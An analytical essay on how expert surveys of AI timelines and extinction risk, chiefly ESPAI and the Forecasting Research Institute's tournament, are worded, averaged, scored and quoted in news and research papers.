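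LEAP's 2026 question about AI causing the deaths of at least 10% of humanity uses the same death toll as the tournament, which makes the two easier to compare. But LEAP's experts are a different panel, answer surveys without debating in teams, and responded after four more years of AI progress. Any or all of these could explain a difference from the tournament's 12%.

### How much does the deadline matter?

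The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The first figure is more than 160 times the second, but the institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

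A question with a longer deadline gave the more useful result. It covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, including extinction, AI causing the human population to fall by at least half, and a large drop in wellbeing. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the concerned group put the probability of such an outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%.

| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
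|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Wider set of bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The concerned group's answer doubled, while the sceptics' rose 250-fold. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 (88% and 90%), so the sceptics weren't simply expecting AI to stay weak this century. Karger's explanation is that the sceptics were also worried about AI but expected any disaster to come much later.

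The question changed both the deadline and the outcome, so we don't know how much each contributed. A halving of the population is still far worse than the tournament's 10% loss, which suggests that the extra 900 years account for most of the difference. These two groups would disagree hugely in a survey that stopped at 2100, but very little in one that covered the next millennium.

In ESPAI, by contrast, limiting the question to 100 years barely lowered respondents' answers, perhaps because each respondent saw only one version and so had no chance to notice that the 100-year answer should be lower.

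### Percentages or "1 in X"?

The largest difference came from an experiment on the public. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who Williams says were largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the experts' 6% and 3%.

The institute then ran a follow-up survey on the same sample. Respondents first saw ten example probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10,000,000 chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. They then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in X in "1-in-X".

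| Median forecast for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Taken literally, the second set of answers implies that extinction from AI is a hundred times less likely than a given person being killed by lightning. Very few people can have held both beliefs at once. Most respondents probably had no definite probability in mind and used the question to judge what counts as a small number. Their answers were fairly close to the question's example of a 1-in-10,000,000 chance of becoming president, as we would expect if they anchored on the examples.

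The follow-up changed the examples and the format together, so it can't show which mattered more. One reader commenting on the institute's announcement thought the odds format alone would lower the answers, because people usually see odds used for very rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for things like elections. Another expected the rare examples to have the larger effect, and suggested testing this by showing some people the lightning example as 0.0003% and having them answer in percentages, while others would see only common events, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die, and answer in odds.

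Research on how people read statistics suggests that the answer format had some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%". So they would have to give a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format to express the same level of worry, which fits the direction of the result. But there's no reason to think this alone could change an answer 600,000-fold. The article also warns that readers may take 1 in 700 for a larger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is larger. Some of the graduates may have made the same mistake and typed a huge X to express a huge risk.

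The institute gave the second format only to the public, so nobody knows how the tournament's experts and superforecasters would have responded. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the format to affect both groups less than the public, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the issue agreed, but said a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

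The tournament's forecasts for earlier dates suggest that experts and superforecasters can give probabilities far below 1%. For extinction from AI by 2030, the median superforecaster gave 0.0001%, or one in a million, without being shown any examples of lightning strikes, and the AI experts' median was 0.02%. This makes it less likely that the experts' 3% for 2100 is just the smallest percentage that came to mind, but they might still have given a different probability in another format. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and the true risk could be higher or lower than any of these figures.

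## Which figure reaches the headlines, and why?

Academic papers that quote a forecast from ESPAI usually give the date for HLMI, while news reports often lead with the risk of human extinction. In 2024, Adamczewski looked at the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey and noted which of its numbers each one reported.

| What the paper reported | Number of papers |
|---|---|
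| HLMI only | 6 |
| HLMI and FAOL | 1 |
| FAOL only | 0 |
| Extinction risk only | 1 |
| Forecasts for two narrow tasks only | 1 |
| No numbers | 11 |

Seven papers gave a forecast for human-level AI. Six of them mentioned only the earlier of the two forecasts, and none mentioned only the later one.

Seven papers is a very small sample. If a third of all papers that quote a forecast gave only FAOL, a random sample of seven would still contain none of them about 6% of the time. A standard 95% interval for the share that give only HLMI runs from 42% to almost 100%. The direction of the preference is more certain than its size. If each of the six papers that gave a single forecast had been equally likely to give either one, the chance of all six giving HLMI would have been 1 in 64.

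That calculation assumes that the papers are a random sample and that their authors chose independently, and neither is quite true. Google Scholar's ranking determined which 20 papers Adamczewski saw, and researchers often copy citations from one another. He calls the count a "brief investigation". Counting every paper that cites the survey would give a much better estimate.

### Which figures do journalists lead with?

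VentureBeat's report on the 2023 survey focused on the dates. Near the top, it gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and includes the condition that science continues undisrupted. The next paragraph adds that FAOL could reach 10% by 2037. The 50% date for FAOL, 2116, appears much further down.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* leads with risk. Its first sentence describes a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which mixes up two of the survey's questions. The median answer was 5% for the question about AI advances in general and 10% for the one about losing control. The sentence also leaves out permanent disempowerment, which both questions included. Gizmodo then reports that about half of the researchers who leaned towards good outcomes gave extinction a "non-zero" chance. The survey found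 that 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so the share who gave a non-zero chance was probably higher.

BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* attributes the same 5% to "over 1,500" researchers, although only 1,321 people answered the general question about extinction. The "over 1,500" may come from another question, where about 1,560 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If so, BroBible counted people who gave higher answers, such as 20% or 80%, as though they had answered 5%.

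The popular science site IFLScience covered the survey in January 2024 in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024). The article quotes the extinction question accurately, including the part about disempowerment, but calls the median of 5% the "mean prediction". The mean was 16.2%, so readers who take "mean" literally will think the average answer was less than a third of its actual value.

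TIME's September 2024 profile *Katja Grace* gives the most careful short summary of the risk figures. It reports that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe outcomes, which keeps both the share of people and the probability they gave. TIME is less careful with the dates. It gives only the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and describes HLMI as machines outperforming humans in "almost every task", although the survey question was about every task. TIME adds that this date was a decade earlier than in the previous survey. Grace and colleagues highlight a 13-year shift in the 50% date, so TIME may have attached the change to the wrong probability.

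The 2024 wave came out in September 2026, during a public argument about whether AI companies were losing control of their systems. Portfolio opens with that argument, but the first survey result it gives is the HLMI date of 2042. It then gives the FAOL date and warns that the answer depends on the question. It later calls the figure for severe outcomes the survey's most quoted number but offers no count to support this.

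SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, gives no date. Its article covers video interviews in which 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discuss the dangers of superintelligence. The videos' makers admit they found interviewees through their own contacts, so SMARTmania also cites ESPAI, which has a broader sample, and reports a mean risk of 18% and a median of 10%.

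| | First result from the survey | Dates for human-level AI | Condition that science continues | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | HLMI: 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | HLMI and FAOL | Kept | Kept |
| TIME | Most gave at least 5% to extinction or similar | HLMI, 10% date only | Kept | "Similarly severe outcomes" |
| Gizmodo | 5% chance of extinction | None | No date given | Dropped |
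| Felton | Odds of about 5% | None | No date given | Kept |
| Portfolio | HLMI: 50% by 2042 | HLMI and FAOL | Dropped | Kept |
| SMARTmania | Mean risk 18%, median 10% | None | No date given | Kept |

Four of these six articles lead with risk, and only two give a 50% date for human-level AI. Both also give the FAOL date, unlike six of the seven papers in Adamczewski's count. Six articles that weren't chosen at random can't establish what journalists do in general, but they show that the 2047 date doesn't dominate news coverage the way it seems to dominate academic citations.

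### What happens to the figures in research and policy papers?

Some researchers report all the details a reader needs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the exact wording of the extinction question, the median, the mean and the number of people who answered. The researchers adapted the question for their own audience, so they needed those details to compare the results. They also list how the two surveys differed.

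People who want a figure only for background have less reason to take such care. The section of *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) on when AGI will arrive gives the older range of 2040 to 2050, taken from a book by Bostrom, and a table of predictions by well-known individuals. It then cites the 2023 ESPAI, but only for the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. It leaves out when the thousands of AI researchers in that survey expected human-level AI.

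*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the 2026 review that gave HLMI the wrong definition, matters more because it was written largely for American policymakers and published by the RAND Corporation, which advises governments. Its summary gives the 2047 forecast for HLMI before the 2116 forecast for FAOL. Neither the summary nor the later account of expert surveys mentions that the forecasts are conditional on science continuing without major disruption.

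The review also claims that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but ESPAI's question tells respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. This mistake makes the two dates appear to fit together, as if machines would be able to do everything by 2047 and companies would take until 2116 to put them to work.

The review's account of expert surveys also misdefines HLMI, as machines working in most professions as well as a typical person, and uses this definition to explain the 69-year gap. HLMI in that sense would naturally come well before the automation of all labor, but the review's summary correctly defines it as machines outperforming humans at every task. Both errors make a puzzling result look sensible, so policymakers who read the review have little reason to suspect that respondents' answers were inconsistent.

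Large language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the human authors checked it. They report that the drafts sometimes "conflated distinct concepts", and that every co-author reviewed every reference before publication. This doesn't establish whether a model or a person introduced the mistakes about HLMI and FAOL. Either way, checking that a reference exists and supports a number won't necessarily catch a wrong description of what the number measures.

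A figure can also keep circulating after its publisher has corrected it. The Forecasting Research Institute initially claimed a 23% chance of rapid AI progress, but the figure was a forecast of panelists' votes. By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the claim in both the paper and its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. In a blog post that month, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still gave the average expert's view as "only a 23% chance".

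### Do people copy the first figure in the abstract?

Many people read only a paper's abstract, so the order of figures there could influence which ones they repeat. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues give the HLMI dates first and introduce the FAOL dates with "however", as if they qualified the main result. The six papers that quoted only the HLMI dates fit this explanation.

The idea that people copy the first forecast they see doesn't explain other choices well. The abstract lists narrow milestones before either set of dates, such as building a payment processing site, that AI had at least a 50% chance of reaching by 2028. These milestones would be the most popular result if people copied the first forecast, but only one of Adamczewski's 20 papers reported them without the later dates, and none of the news reports in the table leads with them.

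The order of the abstract also can't explain the 5% figure, because the median risk isn't in the abstract. The abstract reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a risk of at least 10%. Gizmodo, BroBible and Felton all led with the median, and BroBible did so just before quoting the abstract's first sentence. These writers chose the median, which was easier to state, even though the extinction result in the abstract was the easiest to find.

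### How much do the survey's authors influence the choice?

Journalists may have found the 5% figure in the survey team's publicity. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it listed six findings, and the third was that median respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome a chance of 5% or more. It didn't mention the mean of 16.2% in the announcement.

Gizmodo, BroBible and Felton all reported the median, which AI Impacts had promoted, although the paper also gave a mean three times as high. This is some of the best evidence that the authors' emphasis matters. It doesn't prove that the writers were following the announcement, since many prefer medians for other reasons, but it counts against the idea that they were looking for the most alarming figure.

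The team's emphasis has changed over time. Grace later wrote in AI Impacts' FAQ that the abstract of the 2016 paper covered only timelines, while the FAQ itself calls the median risk of 5% "the headline result". She explains that people had often claimed that nobody working in AI worried about existential risk, and that even uncertain answers are enough to disprove this. She gave TIME a similar reason for running the surveys, saying that people might otherwise be "more wrong about what AI researchers think".

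Grace's 2022 post influenced the headline date more directly. Its first result was the HLMI forecast, which Grace admitted was biased because it left out FAOL, the question with "strikingly later estimates" in 2016. The post gave no new FAOL date, so people who relied on it could not quote one.

In the post, Grace also shortened the extinction questions in a way she would later warn against. She labelled the results "P(doom)=5-10%" and wrote of the chance of "human extinction", putting the full wording, which included disempowerment, in footnotes. She also used "x-risk" for the question about losing control and "extinction" for the general one, though both covered the same outcomes. These labels misled one reader about what the survey had asked. The reader commented that they had at first found x-risk's higher median unsurprising because they thought it was the broader category.

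The authors don't fully control what others take from their work, though. Grace's 2022 post lists 52 links from other websites. Almost half come from articles about effective altruism or its concern for the distant future, many of them copies of a few Vox articles. Most of the rest come from articles about slowing AI down or about extreme risks from AI. None of the 52 titles mentions a date for human-level AI, although the HLMI date was the first result in the post. This is weak evidence, because an article may quote figures that aren't in its title, but it suggests that people often came to the survey because they were already writing about risk.

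The same explanation fits SMARTmania, which needed a risk estimate, not a date, to compare with its interviewees' opinions. It may also help explain Adamczewski's count. Three of the six papers that quoted only HLMI have "existential risk" or "catastrophic risk" in their titles, and an argument that such risks deserve attention now is easier to make with 2047 than with 2116. This is a guess, since nobody has asked the researchers why they left FAOL out.

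AI Impacts' title for the 2024 results contains no forecast date or risk figure and describes advanced AI only as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but Portfolio and SMARTmania each chose figures from the results to report.

### Does a nearer date make better news?

Journalists have a reason to prefer the nearer date, because most adults reading about the survey can expect to be alive in 2047 and almost none in 2116. Their choices are consistent with this. VentureBeat puts three of the four main dates near the top and leaves 2116, the most distant, until later. TIME gives only 2027, the nearest of the four. Gizmodo and Felton omit all four dates but report that AI could write a bestselling novel before 2030.

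However, 2116 also comes last in the abstract, so VentureBeat may just have followed the paper's order. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving journalists the abstract with the HLMI and FAOL sentences in either order and asking them to write an opening paragraph. If they still chose HLMI when FAOL came first, HLMI's earlier date would be the more likely reason.

Reporters may also choose a figure because it has changed since the previous survey. ESPAI asks nearly the same questions each time, so reporters can compare each new wave's forecasts with earlier ones. AI Impacts began its 2023 announcement by reporting that the expected time to human-level performance had fallen by one to five decades. VentureBeat, TIME, Felton, Portfolio and the RAND review all compare at least one forecast with an earlier wave.

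But the size of the change in the forecasts can't explain why people prefer HLMI to FAOL. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier, so anyone looking for the biggest shift would have chosen FAOL. Proportionally, both waits fell by about 35%, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL.

A change since the previous survey explains the popularity of the 5% figure even less well, because the median risk was the same in 2023 as in 2022. Gizmodo and Felton still presented 5% as the main result. The median rose only in the 2024 wave, and Portfolio points out that it had been 5% a year earlier.

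### Is one date simply easier to use than two?

Adamczewski thinks a single headline result will spread whatever the survey's authors do. He argues that presenting HLMI and FAOL separately may sometimes encourage nuance, but more often lets readers pick "whichever of the two results best fits their preconceptions". His count supports the claim that a single result spreads, since only one of the seven papers that gave a forecast gave both. It offers less support for the claim that readers choose according to their preconceptions. If they did, we might expect some sceptics of rapid progress to quote only 2116, and none of the seven papers did, though with so few papers this proves little.

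Quoting only one date also saves a writer from having to explain why machines would probably be able to do every task by 2047 but not every job until 2116. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this gap the "weirdest part of the whole exercise". He wonders whether respondents really expect people to leave AI that is better than them at everything unused for generations, and he suspects that respondents didn't think very hard about it.

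Few writers have room for that discussion in a sentence about timelines. Leaving out 2116 avoids the difficulty, and so does the RAND review's mistaken claim that FAOL depends on deployment. There is no direct evidence that anyone dropped FAOL for this reason. But it would explain why papers leave out the stranger of the two results, even though researchers have more space than journalists and more reason to read past the abstract.

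### How does a share of people become a probability?

The abstract reports that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The first two percentages are shares of respondents, and the 10% is the minimum chance they gave such outcomes. The abstract's wording is accurate but awkward, and writers often simplify it by leaving out the share of respondents.

VentureBeat does this near the top of its article, where it says respondents believe there is "at least a 10% chance" of severe disempowerment or extinction. About half of them gave a lower figure. Further down, the article correctly attributes this view to roughly half of the respondents, so the writer had seen the full result and shortened it for the opening. The later passage has "greater than 10%" instead of "at least 10%", as does a passage that Felton quotes, but both repeat a slip in the survey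 paper.

The median can also be misreported. The median researcher gave a 5% chance, but the answers ranged very widely. Gizmodo's headline, with its "Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance", makes it sound as if the researchers agreed on that figure. This is a smaller mistake than VentureBeat's, because 5% was at least the middle answer, but both outlets leave out the disagreement among researchers.

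The articles show that writers make this change, but their reasons have to be inferred. A probability of extinction is easy to understand and fits in a headline, while the share of people who gave at least a certain probability is harder to follow. Writers may also assume that experts mostly agree on the answer, as they would on an established fact.

Leaving out the share of respondents misleads readers most when the probability is a cutoff, because the researchers choose the cutoff. VentureBeat also quotes a result with a higher cutoff, reporting that 10% of respondents gave outcomes about as bad as extinction a probability of 25% or more. If the abstract had reported that share instead, the same omission would have produced a warning of "at least a 25% chance" from the same answers.

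## Is any one of these figures the right one?

A journalist reporting what AI researchers typically think needs a different number from an official deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster. For ESPAI's 2023 question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the journalist should quote the median of 5%, while the official has good reason to start from the mean of 16.2%. Someone who wants to know how likely the disaster is can't assume either number is right and has to ask how accurate such forecasts have been.

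### When does the choice change a decision?

The median describes typical opinion well because a few extreme answers hardly affect it. But someone weighing expected harm (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability) needs to know how high the high answers are.

Suppose five advisers estimate the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion, and they answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%. A $10 billion precaution would certainly prevent the disaster, so the precaution is worth buying if the chance is above 10%.

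| Method | Combined chance | Expected loss | Buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | $5 billion | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7% | $7 billion | No |
| Mean of probabilities | 15.6% | $15.6 billion | Yes |

If each adviser is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability to use. The 50% answer accounts for $10 billion of the $15.6 billion. If it had been 20%, the mean would have been 9.6% and the precaution would not have been worth its price, although the median would still have been 5%.

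The official may doubt that all the advisers are equally likely to be right, though. If people who give very high answers usually exaggerate, relying on the mean will lead to overspending. So even a decision about expected harm depends on which way of combining answers gives accurate probabilities. Researchers can test that on forecasts whose outcomes they know.

### How did ESPAI's early forecasts turn out?

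Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 wave's median forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing simple Python code. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

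The experts scored 0.21. Their answers implied that AI would reach about nine of the milestones by early 2023, and Levermore judged that it had reached ten. He also checked how the experts would have scored if they had expected every milestone to take more or less time.

| Change to the experts' waiting times | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both) |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
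| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

The experts therefore got the overall pace about right but were worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that AI reached, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, but the matching score shows how little accuracy the experts gained by giving different milestones different chances.

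Levermore also reassigned the forecasts to the milestones at random, which worsened the score to 0.31, but he did this only once. The average score over every possible shuffle would be about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine would score at least as well as the experts did. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that the experts knew which tasks were easier.

The grading also involves judgment. The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to, and labs don't publish everything they can do. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander grades the same forecasts slightly differently, counting a good high school history essay as a success in 2023, while Levermore doesn't. But he also finds no overall bias in the 2016 forecasts, with six milestones dated too early and six too late.

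The 2022 wave did much worse. Alexander finds that nine milestones arrived earlier than the experts expected and none later, but none could have been late yet, because he was writing before 2024, the earliest of their 50% dates. More seriously, eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the experts had given them even a 10% chance of arriving. If the experts' probabilities had been right, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have arrived that early.

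Some of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey began. An AI system called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but ESPAI kept the poker question to match the 2016 wave, and the experts predicted that milestone for 2027. They may have assumed that they had misunderstood the question. That explanation doesn't apply to the five milestones that judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended. The experts had expected those to take between four and ten years.

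These scores can't show whether it is better to ask for years or probabilities, because Levermore scored only the people who gave years. The others gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, which couldn't be scored until the first of those dates arrived in 2026. Their answers don't seem to have a published score yet.

The milestone of writing a Top 40 song shows how such a comparison would work. The people who gave years implied a 50% chance that AI could do it by 2026, and the people who gave probabilities put the chance at 27.5%. If AI could do it by then, the squared error is 0.25 for the first group and 0.53 for the second. If it couldn't, the errors are 0.25 and 0.08. Averaging these errors over all the milestones would show which format was more accurate.

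### Which average has been most accurate?

The geometric mean of odds has a small advantage in larger sets of resolved forecasts. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested several methods on about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds clearly beat both the mean of probabilities and the median. An adjusted version, which pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, did even better.

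A separate test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus produced the same order. The table gives Brier scores with all forecasts weighted equally and with recent forecasts weighted more heavily.

| Method | All forecasts equal | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |

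The choice of average made less difference than the weighting. Even the worst weighted method beat the best unweighted one. Without weights, the gap between the best and worst methods was roughly the difference between a typical error of 36 percentage points and one of 37. The adjustment that helped in the geopolitical study improved the Brier score by only 0.001 here when recent forecasts got more weight, and worsened it by the same amount when they didn't, so its advantage may depend on who is forecasting.

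Older evidence from 11 groups of four people answering trivia questions showed little difference between the mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds. The participants gave probabilities between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two methods usually agree closely.

This evidence counts slightly against ESPAI's use of the mean, but it doesn't offer a practical replacement. Many respondents answer 0% or 100%, which makes the geometric mean of odds unusable without an arbitrary cap. ESPAI's respondents also answer only once per wave, so there are no recent updates to weight more heavily. The tests used yes-or-no questions that have already resolved, while ESPAI's headline forecast comes from combining curves that run for centuries.

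Combining forecasts does at least help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual participants, but the median didn't beat a simple formula that extrapolated current trends.

### Have experts underestimated AI progress?

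The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress on all four benchmarks that the institute highlights. Three tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the fourth was winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the results that AI systems achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
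|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The participants greatly overestimated how fast green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air would advance, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters.

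Experts on the newer LEAP panel made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a programming test. The median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026, and GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and the 14% forecast corresponds to about two. When the survey ran, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 was a clear improvement, but a gap of about three problems between forecast and result is weak evidence for judging a whole panel. Still, the score used to resolve the question can't now be lower than 33%, so the 14% forecast was too low.

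Not every group has underestimated benchmark results. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in its survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue growth.

### Why might these scores not apply to HLMI?

Experts could badly underestimate progress on coding benchmarks and still give dates for HLMI or FAOL that are right or too early. Both milestones require machines to master the hardest work, so faster progress in one area may not bring them forward. Levermore scored forecasts made in 2016 and found that by early 2023 AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and coding, but more slowly in robotics and game playing.

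The milestones also don't provide 32 independent tests. ChatGPT met five of them at once, so one unexpected advance could make a panel look far too cautious, and one unexpected obstacle could make it look far too optimistic. HLMI is a single event decades away, and a good score over five or six years may be weak evidence that a panel can forecast it. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

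We also can't tell from the tournament results whether the experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI or the superforecasters' 0.38% is closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of risks by 2100. If the more accurate participants had consistently given higher or lower estimates, that would have been a reason to move towards their view.

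### One date, two dates, or two points on a curve?

There is no accuracy test for the long-term dates, but researchers still have to choose a headline forecast. Grace and colleagues report HLMI and FAOL separately. Adamczewski pools them so that readers can't pick the one they prefer, though he is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement.

He also advises against reducing the survey to the year with a 50% chance. He would instead say that experts think full automation has a 20% chance of becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For a shorter version, he suggests saying that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

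Giving two points shows that the forecast is uncertain, which a single year doesn't. But the 20% and 80% years depend much more on the averaging method than the 50% year does. Giving only the 50% year, though, leaves out the one-in-five chance before 2048, which may matter most to anyone preparing for an early arrival.

In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Vasco Grilo uses the pooled result to suggest that people have heard dates that are too early. This is fair for anyone who has heard only the HLMI date of 2047, since the pooled curve reaches 50% in 2073. But 2073 is earlier than the FAOL date of 2116, so someone who had heard only that date would have been told too late a date. The claim therefore depends on accepting that answers about occupations belong in the same forecast as answers about tasks.

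Grilo also offers a bet of $10,000, adjusted for inflation, to people who expect superintelligent AI soon. He pays if Metaculus's question about superintelligent AI resolves by the end of 2028, and collects if it doesn't. The bet could test very short timelines, but it can't show whether pooling is right, because 2047 and 2073 are both long after the deadline.

One objection to pooling is that it mixes questions with different definitions and assumptions. If the two milestones are different events, the pooled date doesn't forecast either of them.

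Adamczewski replies that scientists often combine things that are only partly alike, and that ESPAI already pools its two question formats. Anyone who rejects all pooling would have to report the formats separately too, which would give four dates instead of two.

This shows that the survey team can't object to pooling in general, but it doesn't show that the two cases are alike. "A 50% chance within 20 years" describes the same belief about the same event in either format, so someone can accept pooling the formats and still object to combining tasks with occupations. That objection is weaker because the team itself describes the task and occupation questions as logically similar. But even if they are about the same event, separate dates show readers how much the wording matters. Readers who see only 2073 can't know that two random groups of researchers gave answers 69 years apart.

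Adamczewski agrees that the separate results should remain available, so the disagreement is mostly about the headline. I think it is better to give two dates and a sentence about the wording where there is room, because the 69-year gap is one of the survey's most important findings.

### Do experts have a settled opinion to measure?

Survey researchers normally assume that people hold an opinion before anyone asks for it. If a small change of wording moves the answer by decades, many respondents may instead be forming an opinion as they read the question. Averaging their answers more carefully would not then reveal an opinion they already held.

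Alexander makes this argument with a 2010 poll, in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. People with firm views would have given the same answer either way, but a friendlier or colder word could sway people without them. He suspects that many AI researchers also lack firm views. Someone who improves computer vision or teaches robot arms to assemble cars may never have thought about when machines will do everything.

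A survey respondent might choose a number that sounds reasonable. The writer Charles Platt observed that forecasts of human-level AI tend to be about 30 years away whenever people make them. Thirty years is soon enough to be interesting but far enough away that nobody can easily hold the forecaster to it.

Alexander checked for a similar habit by comparing the dates experts gave for the 32 milestones in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The dates should have stayed the same if experts had fixed dates in mind and learned nothing new, and moved six years later if they always gave the same number of years. The median date moved three years later, halfway between the two.

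This could explain why the 2016 wave looked so accurate and the 2022 wave so poor. Experts who always say that a moderately hard task is about six years away will look accurate if it happens six years later and badly wrong if it happens within months, even if their skill hasn't changed. Alexander's explanation is plausible but unproven, since most of the 2022 respondents hadn't taken part in 2016.

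In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace accepts that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable" across different framings. She argues that they are still worth having because governments can't decide to speed up or regulate a technology without guessing at its future benefits and dangers. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of the officials who decide.

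Alexander also rejects replacing all such forecasts with "we don't know". Even in the 2022 wave, the order in which experts expected AI to achieve tasks had a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order, which is poor but better than nothing. He worries that people who hear only that the date is uncertain will use this as an excuse to believe whichever date they already preferred.

### What can identical questions still show?

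A question that makes people give dates that are too early or too late can still show how opinion changes, provided that the wording has about the same effect each time. ESPAI has kept its questions almost identical since 2016, so we can see how much the expected wait for each milestone changed between waves.

| Between waves | Change in the wait for HLMI | Change in the wait for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
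| 2016 and 2022 | 18% shorter (45 to 37 years) | 16% longer (122 to 142 years) |
| 2022 and 2023 | 35% shorter (37 to 24 years) | 35% shorter (142 to 93 years) |
| 2023 and 2024 | 25% shorter (24 to 18 years) | 20% shorter (93 to 74 years) |

The forecast wait has fallen sharply since 2022 on both questions, and by about the same proportion, even though the forecast dates are decades apart. Different random groups answered the two questions, so it would be an odd coincidence if both falls were noise. The waits would also have stayed the same if researchers had merely repeated a comfortable number of years. The shift towards earlier dates after 2022 is therefore better supported than either date.

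Between 2016 and 2022, the forecasts from the two questions moved in opposite directions. This may be because fewer than 100 people answered the FAOL question in 2016. Given the discrepancy, we can't say with confidence how opinion about full automation changed in those years.

The same wording can also have a different effect from one survey to the next. After ChatGPT, the phrase "unaided machines" may have made respondents think of a chatbot they used every day rather than a distant possibility. That alone could have led them to forecast earlier dates. The survey team could check for this by asking some respondents in each wave what they pictured, and seeing whether those descriptions change along with the dates.
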